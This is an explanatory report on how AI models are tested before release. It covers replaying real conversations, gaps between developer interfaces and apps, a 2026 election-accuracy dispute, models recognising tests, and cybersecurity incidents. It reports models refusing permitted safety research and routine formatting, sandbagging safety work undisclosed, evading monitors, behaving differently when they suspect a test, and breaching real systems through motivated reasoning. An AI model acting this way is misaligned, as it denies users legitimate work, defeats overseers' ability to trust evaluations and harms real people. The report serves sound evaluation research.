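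A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted, so the team also had a monitor read GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The monitor found mentions of an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs on ordinary alignment tests, depending on the group of tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations. On this and the other measures, the rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

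In that experiment, GPT-5.2 continued its own old conversations, but in a forecast the new model continues a conversation in which another model wrote the earlier replies. The new model might detect that those replies are not its own.

The newer results are less reassuring. In the Codex replay, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI notes that the last figure is hard to compare because several models produced that traffic. It gives more weight to the judge, which mistook Astra's simulated runs for real ones 42.6% of the time, but this measures only how well another model can tell the two apart. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Excluding those tasks doesn't rule out an effect from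 suspicions that the model didn't write down.

An average can also hide where the suspicion occurs. A commenter on the forum version of the paper by Williams and colleagues asked whether the suspicion is concentrated in the situations that matter most for safety, which would make a low overall rate less reassuring. A reply in the same thread named tool errors as one trigger, and these also occur in real use.

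### WildChat, a public substitute

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish the chats without names. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of the conversations with three GPT-5 models. The resulting forecasts missed the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. Using WildChat, the team correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

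Replaying real conversations gives surprisingly good forecasts, considering that the conversations are two or three years old. The forecasts are accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but they are a weak basis for choosing between two similar models.

A companion study of five OpenAI models, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), found a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat forecasts and real rates. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Replaying WildChat conversations also elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, though the people who wrote those messages had never used a model that did this.

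The forecasts were much worse for agentic behaviour. In six agentic categories, including false claims about tools and finished work, the raw errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. WildChat has few agentic conversations. In the sample that Sheahan and Carroll used, about 67% of conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

Outside evaluators usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for the deception categories grew only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Outsiders also often reach a model through a developer interface without all of the company's safety software. Sheahan and Carroll did not test this difficulty, since they ran the models with OpenAI's full safety software.

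Public conversations also allow comparisons between models from different companies, which don't share their private data. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order.

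They are unsure how to interpret this. WildChat may pick up tendencies that also matter when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall score may largely reflect ordinary faults such as poor handling of uncertainty. They also admit that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out bias.

### What old conversations leave out

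The replay stops after one reply, so users never respond to the new model. If the model agrees too readily with a user's false belief about their health, the simulation can catch the first bad reply, but not what happens after the user has heard twenty of them. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their estimates. But those estimates were of the average rates of the behaviours they tracked, so they could still miss harm that builds up slowly.

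People may also bring new tasks to a better model. The change in conversations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 caused fairly small errors, but these were successive models in one series, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same for a model with very different abilities. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such model, built for long tasks. During limited internal use, OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its existing evaluations had missed, and it paused access while it built better tests and monitoring. Replaying single replies from ordinary chats would be unlikely to reveal failures that develop over a long task.

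The main study also left out some existing traffic: business accounts, software that calls the model through the developer interface, Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. Its forecasts therefore describe only the rest of ChatGPT use. Reweighting can't correct for these exclusions because it needs at least some cases of each kind.

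Privacy measures can affect the results too. OpenAI automatically removes names and other identifying details before a replay. In the GPT-5.5 forecasts, invented facts appeared to become more common, but OpenAI suspected that removing these details had caused false alarms, possibly more for one model than for the other.

### Dependence on the grader

A match between forecast and outcome doesn't show that either figure is right, because the same grader produces both. If the grader misses half the deceptive replies both before and after release, the forecast will look perfect even though the true rate is twice as high. False alarms matter more at these low rates. A grader that wrongly flags one good reply in 10,000 adds 10 cases per 100,000, nearly the whole measured rate for several categories. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had already validated, and they state that their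 rates describe what those graders flag.

To detect deception, the grader depends on a chain of thought that reveals what the model is doing, and that evidence has become less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than that of earlier models to contain incriminating information, and that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to. The news outlet Transformer quoted Marcus Williams, first author of the simulation paper, as very worried that Astra was deliberately doing poor work on safety tasks. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra had done worse on some safety research without disclosing it, and that monitors had mostly missed this. A replay that relied on the same kind of monitor would probably have underestimated how often this behaviour would occur after release.

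### Failures too rare to sample

A sample of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. That figure comes from the formula

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

where P is the chance of at least one failure in the sample, p is the failure's rate and n is the number of conversations. The other nine times out of ten, the developer sees nothing, just as it would if the failure did not exist.

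An audit can miss a failure even when it is in the sample. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times. They found no new kinds in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations. On their assumptions, this rules out new kinds that occur more often than about once in 35,000 replies, because a behaviour at that rate would appear 20 times on average and have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Applying the same standard to a failure that occurs once in 10 million would require about 200 million conversations.

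Sampling risky conversations more heavily can greatly reduce that number. Suppose that the failure occurs only when people discuss mixing household chemicals, that one conversation in 1,000 is about this, and that the failure occurs in one in 10,000 of those conversations. A sample of 100,000 of them would contain about ten failures, and dividing the measured rate by 1,000 would give the rate for all traffic. This works only if the testers guess the right topic, because a larger sample of conversations about household chemicals will not contain a failure that occurs only in conversations about tax returns.

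## Testing the model with the software, tools and safeguards it will have

OpenAI's forecast of calculator hacking failed mainly because its test software differed from the live product. Much simpler tests also differ from the live product. Researchers usually send questions to a model through its developer interface (API), which lets a program submit thousands of prompts and collect the answers. Most people use the finished app or website instead.

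*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared how seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini scored through the developer interface and on the chat website. Between March and May 2026, the researchers gave each version the same questions from nine benchmarks both ways, within seconds of each other. All seven scored higher through the developer interface, by 3.4 percentage points on average. For GPT-5.4 Thinking the gap was 4.6 points, about as large as the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 when both ran through the developer interface.

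Some gaps were much larger. In a test of sycophancy, the model reads a writer's account of a personal dispute and then a version that reverses who was in the wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with the writer both times 28.4 percentage points more often on the website than through the developer interface. The models' ranking could also change. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 scored higher than GPT-5.3 through the developer interface (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower on the website (90.8% to 93.9%). A school that used the developer interface scores to choose between them for pupils who use the website would have picked the model that scored lower there.

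Companies do not disclose exactly which version of a model runs on their websites, so some of the gap may come from different models rather than different software. Either way, the score from the developer interface is a poor guide to what the website's users will get.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* that the gap between a model's behaviour in the app and through the developer interface can go in either direction, so evaluators cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. They had a language model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. They tested both models in the app and through the developer interface, using developer versions that OpenAI offered specifically so that people could evaluate how the app behaves. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful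 behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, through the developer interface as in the app, and it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in the app. ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app. The ratios are rough because there were only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface.

### Where the differences come from

A test and a product can differ in the model version, system prompt, tools, computing budget, scaffolding and safety filters.

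Testers may not know which model they are testing. According to *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, ChatGPT's website does not show logged-out users which model wrote the reply. If those users get a smaller model, a test of the larger one will overstate the quality of their answers, and perhaps how much help a malicious user could get.

A system prompt that restricts a model to a shop's own products lowers both its measured ability to answer tax questions and the risk that it gives bad tax advice. Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the websites' behaviour by adding publicly circulating system prompts. Repeated runs then agreed 95.4% of the time, down from 97.2% without the prompt and close to the website's 94.8%. However, the average gap in accuracy, ignoring direction, fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. The prompts may have been incomplete or out of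 date, but outsiders rarely have better ones.

Apps may also remember a user's earlier chats. According to *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a study of health questions, this memory can change GPT-5.3's answer to the same question. Researchers can set up something similar through the developer interface, but they can't fully copy the app because companies don't document all of its settings.

Web search matters most for recent facts. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) point out in *Inside AI's election news diet* that a model's training ends well before an election, so it has to find current information about a race on the web. Testing a model without search may therefore exaggerate its errors about candidates. Wang and colleagues switched off web search where they could, and told Gemini not to use it, so their 3.4-point figure does not include the effect of search. Tools also create risks, such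 as a model deleting a customer's files, which it could not do if it could only write text.

The computing budget limits how long a model can reason before it answers. Wang and colleagues varied this budget for four models on two benchmarks. Accuracy changed significantly in only one of the eight combinations, by 2.2 points. The benchmarks used short multiple-choice questions, so the result is weak evidence about a programming task that takes hours, where a model that exhausts its budget leaves the work unfinished.

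On long tasks like this, poor scaffolding can make a model look much less capable than it is. Scaffolding tuned to one benchmark can inflate the model's score above what customers will get with ordinary software. Some evaluators run tests inside a real product's agent software, partly to make the tests more realistic.

Safety filters are separate programs that check requests or replies and block some of them. They lower measured risk, but also lower measured usefulness when they block harmless requests. Other safeguards redirect the conversation. For example, OpenAI's app can pass sensitive conversations to a reasoning model. Kirgis and colleagues say outsiders cannot test this at scale through the developer interface.

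### Ordinary use, misuse and safeguards

A test that copies the product can estimate how the model will behave in ordinary use, but a test for misuse needs strong elicitation, including plenty of computing power. How much elicitation is needed depends on whether the evaluator has in mind, for example, one amateur working for a week or a well-funded team working for six months. If the testers fail to get dangerous help from the model, the result means little unless they report their expertise, time, tools and budget.

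A model's performance under strong elicitation is a misleading measure of how it will perform in ordinary use. Suppose engineers spend a week refining a prompt about ballot rules and reach 98% accuracy. A voter who types "can i still vote" will not be using that prompt. The EU's Code of Practice covers both elicitation and the expected context of use.

Judging the safeguards requires testing the same model with and without them. Let *a* be the share of dangerous requests for which the model gives useful help when it has no safeguards, and *s* the share of that help that gets past the safeguards. The rate in the finished product is then

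r = a × s.

Suppose a product gives useful help in 3% of test cases. The model might be able to help in 60% of cases, with safeguards that let through 5% of that help, or it might be able to help in only 3%, with safeguards that stop nothing. The test result is the same either way. But if a filter fails, or someone uses the model through an interface without one, the rate rises to 60% in the first case and stays at 3% in the second.

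Testers should also send harmless requests through both configurations, because a filter that blocks everything would have a perfect *s* of zero. The two quantities are harder to separate when part of the protection comes from training the model to refuse, because nobody can switch that training off like a filter. The developer may need to test a version of the model without it, and outsiders can seldom get such a version. For models with downloadable weights, the test without filters also tests realistic use, since anyone who downloads the model can run it without filters.

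| Question | Configuration | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| How well does the product serve its users? | The finished app with its normal settings, tools and safeguards | An error rate for that app during the test period |
| How well will the model work in a company's own software? | The developer interface with the company's system prompt, tools and filters | A claim about that software, but not about the provider's app |
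| Which model is better under equal conditions? | The same prompts, tools and computing budget for each model | A ranking under those conditions, which may change in the products |
| What could a capable attacker get from the model? | Strong elicitation, ample computing, filters off | A minimum level of ability if testers succeed, and a limited reassurance if they fail |
| Do the safeguards work? | The same requests with and without safeguards, including harmless ones | The share of dangerous help stopped and of harmless requests blocked |
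| Has the product changed? | The same questions at regular intervals in the live app | Roughly when it changed, but not why |

### The dispute over a 2026 election test

Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, people disagreed about which of these configurations a test had used. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to test seven AI platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. Its founder reported the interim results on 26 October (Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*).

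By then Dewey Digital had collected 151,872 answers about voting rules and about every candidate in 63 close races for the House, the Senate and governorships. It took the questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. That is a good way to get ordinary wording, though people may write differently to a chatbot than in a search box.

The researchers counted an answer about voting logistics as wrong if any fact in it was inaccurate or out of date. They separately counted answers that could mislead a voter into, for example, missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. Gardner's announcement does not state who or what judged the answers, or how large the October sample was, but Gardner promises the full methodology with the final report.

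In that sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could mislead a voter. The share of wrong or outdated answers was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If each platform supplied an equal share of the answers, the other four averaged about 7%. On the same assumption, the overall rate would drop from 13.9% to about 10.6% if Claude's true rate were the same as ChatGPT's, so the overall rate depends considerably on whether the test treated Claude fairly.

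The test also found that Spanish questions about voting produced a refusal, an error or no answer in 32% of cases, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. This gap differs from the one that de la Fuente and colleagues reported between languages, which came mostly from incomplete answers.

Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on the web interface.

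The objection is plausible. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes safeguards that direct people to accurate voting information, and a test that bypassed them would overstate the errors voters see. However, all three Claude models that Wang and colleagues tested did worse on the website than through the developer interface. The researchers had turned web search off and their benchmarks contained no questions about voting rules, so the results don't refute Anthropic, but they do show that models don't always do better on the website.

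The strength of the nonprofit's reply depends on how many questions it used in its check. If it put 100 questions to each interface, error rates of 33% and 25% would look comparable, because the margin of error on the difference would be about 12.5 percentage points. With 1,000 questions on each, the margin would be about 4 points, which is smaller than the 8-point difference.

A test like the one by Wang and colleagues could settle the matter. The nonprofit would submit the same voting questions to the website and the developer interface at the same time, several times each, and give the answers to graders who don't know which interface produced them. It would decide beforehand how large a difference matters, and publish the answers and grading instructions afterward. Anthropic would disclose the model version, search settings and safeguards active on each interface. If Claude made as many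 errors on the website, the objection would fail. If it made far fewer, the one-in-three figure would describe the developer interface but not what most voters saw.

Testing the consumer products from the start avoids the dispute, and States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) did this with three kinds of account. Different accounts are useful because answers about elections can vary by user, as Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports. The researchers in that article thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about accuracy or bias.

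Companies have raised this objection before. After election officials rated chatbots' answers in 2024, Meta told Quartz that the study had "analyzed the wrong Meta product", because Llama 2 was a model for developers.

### Products that change after the test

A test of the right product can still go out of date within weeks. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results with those of an earlier project that had given the same models the same 14 opening prompts in August. In August, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive through the developer interface. In October the ratio was roughly reversed, although the model's name in that interface had not changed. ChatGPT-4o's results were about the same on both dates, so a difference in procedure is unlikely to explain the change.

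Claude changed during the election campaign too. In mid-October Anthropic announced that Claude would start using official voting data from the nonprofit Democracy Works, as The News International reported in *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026). EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) said the change was expected later that month. An error rate for October could therefore combine answers from before and after the change. Comparing the developer interface early in the month with the website at the end of the month would mix the effect of the interface with that of the new data.

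The way people use a product also changes over time. In a one-week sample from before mid-October, Anthropic found that 0.51% of US conversations in its consumer app were specifically about elections or voting. On Election Day the share was more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide on judicial races and ballot measures. The nonprofit's sample of House, Senate and governors' races did not include those contests.

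Repeating a test can reveal such changes. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) put questions to 12 models almost daily for this purpose. States United Democracy Center ran two rounds of tests, in late 2025 and early 2026, and found that accuracy had improved. But without access to the provider's software, an outsider can't tell whether a change came from a new model, a revised system prompt or a new filter. The provider could help by announcing changes and keeping the old version available for comparison.

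### Models inside other companies' products

A provider can test its own app. But when another company builds a product on the model, that company chooses the system prompt, tools and filters, and the provider may never see the finished product. If the weights are downloadable, the provider may not even know the product exists.

Suppose the county election office buys a chatbot that a software firm built on Claude through the developer interface. Safeguards that work only in Anthropic's app will not protect voters who use the chatbot. A test through the developer interface may be more relevant to them, even if Anthropic's objection is correct about its own app. But the firm's system prompt and search tool could make the answers better or worse, so the firm has to test the finished chatbot.

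The provider can prepare for products it will not see by testing a range of configurations, including a careless one with broad access to tools and no added filters. It can then tell customers which safeguards the test results depend on. General advice may not be enough. In 2024 Meta referred developers building on its model to a guide that, according to Fortune (2024), may not have covered elections.

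Even the model may differ from the one the provider tested. Companies that host open-weight models sometimes have a reason to serve a compressed copy, which is cheaper to run. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a way to check. For each prompt, the tester collects one answer from the host and several from a trusted copy of the model, then finds where the host's answer ranks among the others. If the models are identical, the ranks across many prompts should be evenly spread. The prompts need to look ordinary, because a dishonest host could send suspicious ones to the genuine model. The method requires a trusted copy, so a customer can't use it on a model whose weights the provider keeps private.

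## When a model can tell a test from real use

Even if the election office tests its chatbot with real voters' questions, in the finished app, with every tool and filter switched on, the result can mislead. Some detail may lead the model to treat the session as a test and answer more carefully than it would for a voter. An evaluator can't fix this problem permanently, because one model may treat a setup as ordinary use while its successor readily recognizes the same setup as a test.

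Vishwarupe and colleagues call the resulting gap in behaviour the evaluation differential. For any behaviour,

ED = P_test − P_use,

where P_test is how often the behaviour occurs when a task comes in test-like surroundings, and P_use is how often it occurs when the same task comes in surroundings like those of real use. If the behaviour is harmful, a negative differential means that tests understate it. The definition makes no claim about whether models are aware in any deeper sense, since it compares only what a model does in the two settings.

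Vishwarupe and colleagues use two imaginary models to prove that averaging over more tests cannot reveal the differential. In a version of their example, one model never deceives users in test-like settings and always does elsewhere, while the other deceives them half the time in every setting. When half the cases are test-like and half are not, both models deceive users 50% of the time, but the differential is −100 percentage points for the first and zero for the second. Using only test-like cases would be worse, because the first model would get a perfect score.

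The formula also shows how much a test can suppress a behaviour before a safety claim fails. In the earlier example of a 5% scheming rate and a 10% limit, the claim holds as long as the test suppresses scheming by no more than 5 percentage points. To check this, evaluators have to run the same tasks in both kinds of surroundings and score them the same way. Some tasks exist only as tests and have no real version to compare, in which case Vishwarupe and colleagues would call the claim undetermined. They applied their idea to published incidents but did not measure any model's differential. Most evaluators instead measure how well a model recognises a test, which is easier.

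### Three measures of recognition

The simplest way to measure how often a model recognizes a test is to count its unprompted remarks about tests in its reasoning and replies, much as OpenAI did for its replayed conversations. This count misses any recognition that the model does not write down, so it is closer to a lower bound.

Studies of models' internal activity suggest that models may often recognize a test without saying so in what they write. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic translated a model's internal activity into text and found signs of test recognition on about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations.

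In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for a similar signal in six models with downloadable weights. They used an internal measure of how test-like a prompt seemed to the model, and compared prompts from an honesty benchmark with real messages from WildChat. At each model's best layer, a random benchmark prompt scored higher than a random real message over 70% of the time. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the benchmark contained no hint that the model was aware of being tested, and the measure barely predicted which answers did. This doesn't prove that the models suspected a test without mentioning it, because benchmark questions and chat messages also differ in style. Artificially strengthening the signal did make models mention tests more, so it has some connection with what they write.

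Evaluators can also ask a model after a task whether it was being tested, but the question itself suggests the idea, and the answer depends on the wording. Anthropic's researchers found that a general question such as "What's going on?" often got a different answer from a pointed one about the internet connection.

The third method is the paired comparison that OpenAI used on its Codex replays, in which a model has to say which of two transcripts is real. The model knows that one of them is a test, can compare the two, and has nothing else to do. During an actual task it has a single conversation and no such hint. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the comparison as nearer to an upper bound. Neither bound is strict, because a remark about tests may be speculation that the model then drops,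 and a better prompt might help it tell the transcripts apart.

### Cues in the task and cues in its surroundings

A model may recognise a test from the task itself, such as an unusually convenient chance to do harm, or from the surroundings, such as a tool that returns implausible results. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) separates these two kinds of cue. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They tested whether GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research when working as research assistants inside an AI company.

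Souly and colleagues built on Petri, in which one model, the auditor, plays the user and makes up the result of every tool call by the tested model. They added a system prompt and tools modelled on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They then summarised each task from records of AISI staff's own work with Claude Code and had the auditor stage it again. Because the real and simulated sessions contained the same tasks, the tested models had to rely mainly on the surroundings to tell them apart. The best of the three Claude models picked out the simulated session only 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance.

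The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise as tests, even with the same software, and the models often cited the high stakes as the reason for their answers. Souly and colleagues think this may be partly unavoidable, because companies probably do not yet give models such work. If a company did, the high stakes might make the model suspect a test there too, in which case its behaviour in the test would still be a fair guide to its behaviour in real use. The same argument does not apply when an implausible tool result makes a model suspect a test, because real tools would not produce that result.

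Across the scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. The figures for Opus 4.5 were 12.7% and 17.1%. But when asked directly, Opus 4.5 was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at telling tests from real use, so its fewer remarks did not mean it was worse at recognizing tests. GPT-5 made no such remarks, but the team could not read its reasoning.

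These rates also depend on which attempts the evaluator counts. Petri's auditor can go back and try another approach when the tested model voices suspicion, so the last attempt tends to contain fewer suspicious remarks from the model than the average attempt. Reporting only the last attempt would make the test look more convincing than it was.

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few runs, but the ones that people then read were all false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 did often refuse to help with research they objected to, such as work to reduce a model's self-preservation. The team later saw the same behaviour while working on the study, when Sonnet 4.5 declined to format some text because the research involved deception. This is only an anecdote, but it is direct evidence that a behaviour seen in the test also occurs outside it.

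### Making simulated tests harder to recognise

Replaying real conversations leaves few cues of either kind, as OpenAI's low awareness rates in ChatGPT traffic suggest. But it can't test high-stakes situations that don't occur in those conversations. In September 2026, Ahlqvist and colleagues published two techniques for making invented situations more convincing.

In the first technique, critique refinement, the auditor drafts its next move and a copy of the tested model criticises whatever looks staged. The auditor revises the draft, and another copy chooses the version that looks more like real use. In the main experiment, four drafts went through two rounds of this at every turn. The second technique, DISH, runs the tested model inside real agent software such as Claude Code and intercepts the traffic so that the auditor can supply the replies. The model then receives the same system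 prompt, tool descriptions and reminders as in real use.

The table gives the share of comparisons in which the tested model rated the simulated transcript as more realistic than a real one, so 50% would again mean the model was guessing.

| Tested model | Ordinary audit, 149 scenarios | With critique refinement | Ordinary audit, 24 coding scenarios | With DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
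| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Even after critique refinement, Sonnet 4.6 chose the real transcript about three times in four, and Opus 4.8 did so 93% of the time. DISH produced statistically significant gains only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. In the coding scenarios, the two techniques together did better than either alone for every model, but reached only 9% on GPT-5.5. Critique refinement, unlike DISH, also reduced unprompted remarks about tests, though GPT-5.5 made few to begin with.

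A copy of the tested model both coaches the auditor and judges the result, so part of the gain may come from fitting the test to what that model rates as realistic. This is a smaller fault than it sounds, since the setting has to look realistic to the tested model. But it does let the model influence its own test. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of collusion, though they did not investigate the possibility.

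The drawback is that audits drift from their purpose. If an auditor is supposed to tempt a model into sabotage, the most natural next move often leaves the temptation out. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the audit followed its instructions, GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.88 to 0.73, and the other models' scores fell less. The cause was GPT-5.5's advice as critic. About 9% of its critiques considered the audit's purpose, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. When Opus 4.8 replaced it as critic, the audits followed their instructions again. The gains in realism also remained in scenarios where the audit had stayed close to its instructions, so they were not just a result of drift.

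The models also misbehaved differently in the more realistic audits. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic, unrequested steps, such as emailing a regulator. The realistic versions usually gave it a person to consult, and it raised its concerns internally instead. Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests in the ordinary audits but went along with harm that was part of routine work in the realistic ones. Overall, the score for concerning behaviour rose for three models and fell for GPT-5.5.

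Ahlqvist and colleagues also used a similar amount of computing for longer audits, with 235 auditor turns instead of 30. The longer audits revealed more concerning behaviour than critique refinement did, but were less realistic. An evaluator looking for the worst behaviour might therefore prefer them, unless the model seems to be behaving well because it recognises that it is being tested.

To measure the effect of the surroundings alone, the team started simulations from the opening messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared each with the original. With either technique alone, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 still mistook the simulation for the real session less than 20% of the time. The older models in the AISI study performed close to chance on a similar comparison. The two setups differ, but the contrast suggests that newer models can recognise simulated surroundings that older models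 would have taken for real.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The most direct evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, as Vishwarupe and colleagues report. Researchers altered a model's reasoning during tests for scheming. Covert behaviour became more common when they suppressed thoughts about being in a test, and less common when they introduced such thoughts. Earlier training had reduced the model's covert behaviour but had also increased its thoughts about tests, so some of the improvement may disappear where nothing resembles a test. The experiment can't show how much, because a test with those thoughts suppressed still differs from real use in other ways.

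Unrealistic tests can also exaggerate a danger. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a study of Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic surroundings and fewer nudges towards misbehaviour cut measured sabotage to almost zero. In their view, current models rarely seem to game evaluations.

According to Heidari and colleagues, who cite a 2026 Anthropic document, an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned tests so often that the results would have been unreliable. The evaluator did not conclude that the model was dangerous. If a model behaves well while remarking that it is being tested, the evaluator can't tell whether it would behave well otherwise. Clear misbehaviour would still have been worth reporting.

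AISI, by contrast, published the result of its sabotage study despite mention rates of up to 36.3%, but called it "initial evidence" and listed evaluation awareness among the limitations. This is more useful to readers, provided that anyone who repeats the result also repeats the limitations.

### Real systems mistaken for simulations

A model can also mistake a real setting for a simulation. In 2026 several companies disclosed that models in cybersecurity tests had reached real systems. OpenAI reported in July that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026)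 describes them, and the company later found a fourth.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it with access. Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been misinformed and had arguably been reasonable to treat what they found as part of the exercise.

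In September Anthropic revised this explanation. It now thinks that its model Claude Mythos 5 reasoned in a biased way, and that Anthropic should not have inferred the model's beliefs from what it wrote. When Anthropic showed Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident separately, the model classed 79% as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated the systems as real in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions.

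Anthropic also reran parts of the incident with stronger evidence that the surroundings were real. At one point, Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs with this evidence, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in roughly 45% of runs either way. An explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped the original plan, but in 22% of runs the model then looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

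Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Further evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice that access was forbidden cut the share of runs in which the model acted against the target from about 69% to 23%, and a note from the operator cut it to zero. A model can therefore recognise that a setting is real and still cause harm, so tests also need to show whether it checks that it has permission.

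AISI had its own incident in July. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, some directed at real people, in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that in Anthropic's case the models got internet access by accident, while AISI had granted it on purpose. AISI had also switched off the providers' misuse filters to measure what a capable attacker could do.

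### What Mythos 5 wrote and what it did

In November a team at AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a detailed study of the most serious case. During long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a summary. The team took the summary from just before a harmful step and added up to 16 statements indicating that the person affected was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. Mythos 5 then continued the task in a simulator without internet access.

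After about four additions, the model usually answered, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person and go beyond its task. Yet it continued in all 25 runs with all 16 additions. When the team also added an explicit instruction not to attack, the model continued in three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often went ahead in situations where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm a real person. When the team asked only whether the person was real, this gap between the models' answers and actions was clear in just three models. An evaluator who asks a model about its situation may therefore learn what the model can work out, but not what it will do.

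Mythos 5's faulty reasons always favoured the conclusion that the person was simulated. For example, it sometimes treated a system date in 2026 as a sign of staging, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it arose because training rewarded the model for finishing tasks, but their evidence for this is indirect.

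They also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see how common such attacks were. Mythos 5 reached the last stage of an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rate was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, and zero for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5.

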